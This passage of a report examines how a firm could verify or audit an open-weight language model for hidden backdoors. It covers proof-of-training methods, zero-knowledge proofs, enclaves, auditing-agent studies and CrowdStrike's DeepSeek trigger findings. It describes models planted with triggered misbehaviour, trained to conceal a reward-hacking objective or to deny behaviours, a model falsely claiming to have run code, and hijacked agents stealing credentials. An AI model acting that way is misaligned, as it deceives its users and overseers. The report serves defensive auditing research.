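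The researchers tested the protocol by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoors made the models refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. In three of the models, the poisoning became visible when it affected about 10% of a batch. In Llama 3.2, with one billion weights, it became visible only at 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. The protocol also caught a trainer who secretly ran as many as three extra poisoned steps.

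These results may matter for a careless insider. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the Llama model refused 56% of requests that contained the trigger and about 8% of those that didn't. But 10% is roughly 60,000 times the share of poison that Souly and colleagues needed in their largest model's training data. At that smaller share, most batches would contain no poison. The experiments with Proof-of-Training-Steps don't show that it could detect so little.

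The protocol also requires the auditor and trainer to use identical hardware. It doesn't suit LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses fewer resources and leaves the last layer unchanged. Replaying the whole step exactly would expose even one substituted example. The protocol uses less computation but misses small amounts of poisoned data.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

The methods described so far require the verifier to see the training data and the weights, which many companies would refuse to show. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and the weights. These keep both hidden from everyone else and prevent the developer from changing them. The developer then proves that a stated training procedure, applied to the committed data, produced the committed weights. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights.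 The proof covers every training step and leaves no tolerance to exploit.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets auditors ask further questions after such a proof. In principle, the firm could ask how many training documents contain "lighthouse" and get a provably correct answer without seeing any of the documents.

The obstacle is computing time, because the developer has to turn every calculation in every training step into equations the proof system can handle. In 2023, Garg and colleagues needed 72 seconds to prove one training pass of a logistic regression, a model far simpler than a neural network. Kaizen, a system from 2024, handles an image classifier with about ten million weights. Srivastava and colleagues put its proving time at 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes.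 Even at 15 minutes, a run of 100,000 steps would need nearly three years of proving. That classifier seems to be the largest neural network for which either group cites a timed proof of ordinary training steps, and the firm's model has 800 times as many weights.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. In their system, published in October 2026, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights score on it. This does not prove the training steps, although the paper's title refers to a proof of training. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but these times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. Verification took less than half a second.

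This is an advance for anyone checking a secret model's benchmark score, because the developer can't tune the model to questions the auditor hasn't chosen yet. But it proves nothing about how the developer trained the model.

### Hardware that signs the result

A developer can also train inside an enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the training program when it loads, and the program computes a hash of the data it reads. When training ends, the chip signs an attestation that this program, given this data, produced these weights. The verifier can check the signature without rerunning the training, and the data can remain secret.

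The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to read the training program to check that it hashes all the data it uses. The chip's signing key must also stay secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, because the attacker could then sign false attestations. They also say that enclaves slow training, citing NVIDIA's H100, but give no figure to compare with their own method's slowdown of 1.2 to 1.4 times.

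Enclaves still look more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for a large private model, because the chip runs ordinary training and doesn't have to prove each calculation. Users have to trust the chip company instead of the developer, which is probably an improvement when the developer is an unknown account.

### A true record of poisoned training

If the base model's developer had unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents from the web, a perfect proof would correctly confirm that the developer trained the model on them, and the model would still have the backdoor. The proof is valuable when the data is public, though, because people who search the data for poison know they have the right files. If the data is secret, the firm learns only that the weights came from a dataset with a certain hash.

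A proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor by tampering with only those numbers.

Hardly any of the models already on Hugging Face can have a proof of this kind, because it requires checkpoints, batches and settings that developers have to save during training. A developer who didn't keep them could train the model again, but would probably get different weights, so the new record wouldn't apply to the old file.

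Fine-tunes are much cheaper to reproduce. Training an eight-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^18 calculations. At the speed and price assumed earlier for Apertus, that is a little over three chip-hours, or less than $7. If the uploader were willing to publish the fine-tuning data and settings, the firm could repeat the fine-tune and use its own copy, so it would no longer matter whether the uploader's file was genuine. The firm would still have to trust the base model and check the data for poison.

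## What can an independent audit establish?

If the uploader won't publish the fine-tuning data, the firm can't repeat the training, but it could pay for an independent audit. This is an investigation of the model by people who didn't build it and don't gain from a favourable result. Their access largely determines what they can find out. Each row of the table adds one kind of access to those above it.

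| Auditor's access | Questions it can help to answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How does the model behave on the inputs the auditor thought of? | Does it behave differently on others? |
| Weights | Which model does it descend from? Does anything look suspicious in its activations, or in how it responds to more training? | What did it learn from? |
| Training data and code | Does the data contain examples of the behaviour? Does retraining reproduce it? | Is the record complete? Who added the examples, and why? |
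| Staff and internal documents | Did anyone ask for the behaviour, or know about it? | Has anyone lied or deleted something? |

An auditor of a hub model usually has the weights but no training data and no staff to question. *ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, assumes these conditions.

### Can auditors find a behaviour that someone has hidden?

Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known exercise, described in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 exercise, being able to send queries was not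 enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, which can investigate any number of models and start afresh each time.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had behaved that way.

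The models often revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only examples of good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher version also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and the two versions of this training produced 56 models.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

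| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

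The three best tools needed control only over the model's input text, and they relied on another language model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

Access to the weights helped little. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five tools that used the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Some tools gave the agent false leads, because a model altered to be more honest often confessed to faults it didn't have. In other cases the agent didn't follow up a good lead. One tool found signs of programming-competition problems in a model that faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, but the agent kept asking general questions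 about puzzles. A more capable agent might make better use of such evidence.

How the researchers trained the suspect mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on them. Someone planting a backdoor would probably train the model on examples of the payload rather than essays about it, so the lower figure is the better guide for the firm.

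Even 22.2% may overstate how well an audit would work in practice, because the agent knew that every model had something to find and it had ten guesses. A real auditor also has to decide whether there is anything to find, and the test can't measure a false-positive rate because it contains no clean models.

### How close are these behaviours to a hostile backdoor?

Many of the 14 behaviours show up in ordinary conversation. The agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone. It would have had much more trouble with the cooking assistant, which behaves normally until someone mentions a lighthouse.

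The behaviour most like a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed it. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training. Microsoft's scanner starts in much the same way. The agent's technique may also depend on heavy poisoning, since half of the conversations used to plant such a behaviour demonstrated it.

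Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed gradually during training. This is a serious limitation for a company auditing its own frontier model. It matters less on a hub, where an attacker would quite likely download a good model, fine-tune it briefly to plant a backdoor and upload the result.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

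An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour may not need to know what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already misbehaves in some situation should need only a slight change to misbehave everywhere. A clean model has more to learn, and the restriction makes learning difficult. They measure the result with

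R = e(p) / e(100%)

where e(p) is how strongly the behaviour appears after training a share p of the adjustable weights. A value near 1 means that the restriction hardly slowed the model down.

The researchers tried this on five models with eight billion weights, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack produced the bad behaviour about as often in these models as in clean controls. They then trained each model on 450 examples that did not contain the trigger. With 5% of the weights free to change, all five backdoored models learned their bad behaviour faster than the controls did. The share has to be roughly right, because neither kind of model learns anything if too few weights can change, and both learn the behaviour if all of them can.

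The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, claim to have run code when it hadn't. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours the search had not found: angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still uncertain. The auditor also has to guess which behaviour to test for. The firm could test for a dozen plausible payloads, using the well-known base model as a control, but it would be unlikely to include praise of turnips.

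### Finding a condition without finding a motive

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether political references affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the model's instructions and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 answers in all. Some versions added that the code was for a certain kind of organisation, or for one in a certain place, which was irrelevant to the task.

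With no such addition to the instructions, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Each rate comes from only 250 answers. If the additions had no effect and all the answers were independent, chance would produce an increase this large in about one of the 120 comparisons. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike's more general finding, that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement led to significantly less secure code, is more convincing. Another language model scored the answers. In a sample of 85 that a person also checked, it scored 91% correctly.

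R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the answer in detail. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the refusals must come from the model.

The model shows the condition and the harmful behaviour of a backdoor, but a backdoor also has to be planted on purpose, and CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the effect. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the code it writes. An auditor would need the training data and probably DeepSeek's internal documents to establish whether the behaviour was intended, though insecure code is a problem for a company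 that writes software for a Tibetan organisation whether it was intended or not.

Other contexts don't seem to have this effect. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared code written for neutral requests with code for industries such as nuclear power and banking. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the industry ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's finding, because the *SecDrift* requests included no political references and R1 produced code for only 43% of them. The results also depend heavily on the measuring tool. A manual check of 90 programs, in categories where the scanners had found nothing, revealed real vulnerabilities in 24.

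Government evaluators have found conditional behaviour as well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested a Chinese open-weight model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks. The most likely explanation is that its safety training covered openly malicious requests better than agentic tasks, but the tests can't confirm this. The report covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but does not include a search for backdoors.

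### Who would audit a model on a hub?

Governments mostly choose to test models that are already well known. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before the planned release of its weights. In August, Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House had excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing.

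Many developers of open-weight models do little testing suited to open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was evaluated using all four practices the paper proposes, and most were evaluated using none of them.

Testing before release is particularly valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, in the same way.

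Illinois passed the first US state law requiring AI developers to hire independent auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed it in July 2026. The audits are annual, and the requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

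The law won't help the firm with its download. It applies to large frontier developers, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the financial threshold at $500 million. An unknown account that fine-tunes other people's models is presumably far below that. The auditors also check whether a developer complies with the law, which is a different task from searching weights for hidden behaviour. Even if the base model's developer passed its audit, the result wouldn't cover what a stranger did to the model later.

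### Cost and independence

Semgrep argues that AI needs trusted third parties because buyers of ordinary software don't rely on vendors to certify their own products. Those buyers have penetration testers, code auditors and public lists of known flaws. Semgrep wants AI developers to let independent parties examine their data, filtering and training. This argument works well for models from established companies, which have something to show an auditor and a reputation to lose.

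Auditing a whole hub is much harder. If a careful audit takes one person a week and people work 44 weeks a year, auditing all 3.27 million repositories would take about 74,000 person-years, and thousands more repositories appear every day. Auditing the 2,875 models that *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined, which accounted for almost half of all downloads, would take about 65 person-years. A hub or a government could afford that, but it would not cover the firm's obscure fine-tune.

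Under the Illinois law, the developer pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Public funding removes this conflict but can create another. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a 2025 press release, quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that the results show "American AI dominates". CAISI's measurements may be sound, but a reader could reasonably want someone with no stake in which country leads in AI to repeat them. This is possible with open-weight models because anyone can download the same files, but a customer who uses a model only through its developer's service can't be sure of testing the same version as the auditor.

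### Tying a report to the exact files

An audit report covers the version the auditor tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It chose the version with 8-bit weights over the unquantized one because Z.ai seemed to be serving the 8-bit version to its own users. CAISI warned that tests through online services might give different results.

CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to make sure that quantization hadn't noticeably weakened the model. This is a sensible test of ability, but a rare behaviour could appear or disappear without affecting either score. Someone running a four-bit copy of GLM-5.2 therefore can't assume that every finding still applies.

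A signature can prevent confusion about which version of a model a report covers. The auditor lists the hash of every file tested, including the chat template, along with the settings, tests, results and date, then signs the whole report. Users can check their download against the report as they would against a developer's signed manifest. A quantized copy would need a new audit, or at least a shorter test of what had changed. Auditors also need a way to withdraw a report if they later discover a mistake.

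### A modest audit for the firm

A competent auditor hired by the firm for two weeks could read the template and the configuration, confirm the base model by comparing weights, and use Kane and colleagues' method to look for a few feared behaviours. The auditor could also run an investigating agent in the background at little cost.

The auditor should probably spend most of the time testing the model on the firm's own work. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, since general benchmarks are not enough. For this firm, the tests would use its own instructions and kinds of document, and the names of its clients and their competitors. The auditor could give the same tasks to the base model, quantized in the same way, and look for differences.

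An auditor needs many tests to detect a small effect. The auditor would need about 410 answers with the suspected reference and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one CrowdStrike reported, from 19% to 27.2%. Testing 20 client names would take over 8,000 answers, and more if the auditor corrects for false alarms across the 20 comparisons. A model with eight billion weights can generate that many answers overnight on suitable hardware, but another program would have to score them.

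An auditor could report that a model showed no sign of certain behaviours under certain conditions. A cooking assistant that shows one of those behaviours only when a prompt mentions a lighthouse would get the same report if no test prompt mentioned one.

### Limiting what the model can do

If doubt remains, the firm can limit the damage from hidden behaviour. In NIST's simulated tests, agents that had followed an attacker's instructions sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. This required the ability to send email, reach the internet, run programs and read passwords. A model that summarises contracts needs none of these abilities, so the firm could run it on a machine with no outgoing connections, give it read-only copies of the documents it needs, and have a person approve anything sent outside the firm.

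These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger. If the shopping agent that Fogel and colleagues tested had been able to contact only the shop, it could not have sent card details to a stranger's server.

The firm should also log every prompt, answer and command, along with the hash of the model that produced them. If someone notices a strange answer months later, the log will contain the prompt that caused it, and an investigator can try removing one phrase at a time until the behaviour stops. Logs are much less likely to reveal a backdoor if nobody has noticed a strange answer. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers a day, the payload appears in one of every 10,000, and staff read 1% of the log. They would find the payload once every 1,000 days on average. Software can check every entry for something specific, such as an unfamiliar web address, but that again requires guessing what the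 payload is. The log will also contain clients' confidential documents, so the firm has to protect it as carefully as the originals.

Permissions and logs protect least when the harmful output looks like an ordinary answer. If a model that summarizes contracts for a law firm misstates one clause whenever a particular company is involved, it can do harm without an internet connection, because a lawyer who trusts the summary will pass the mistake on. The firm could have someone check every summary against the contract, but then the model would save very little time.
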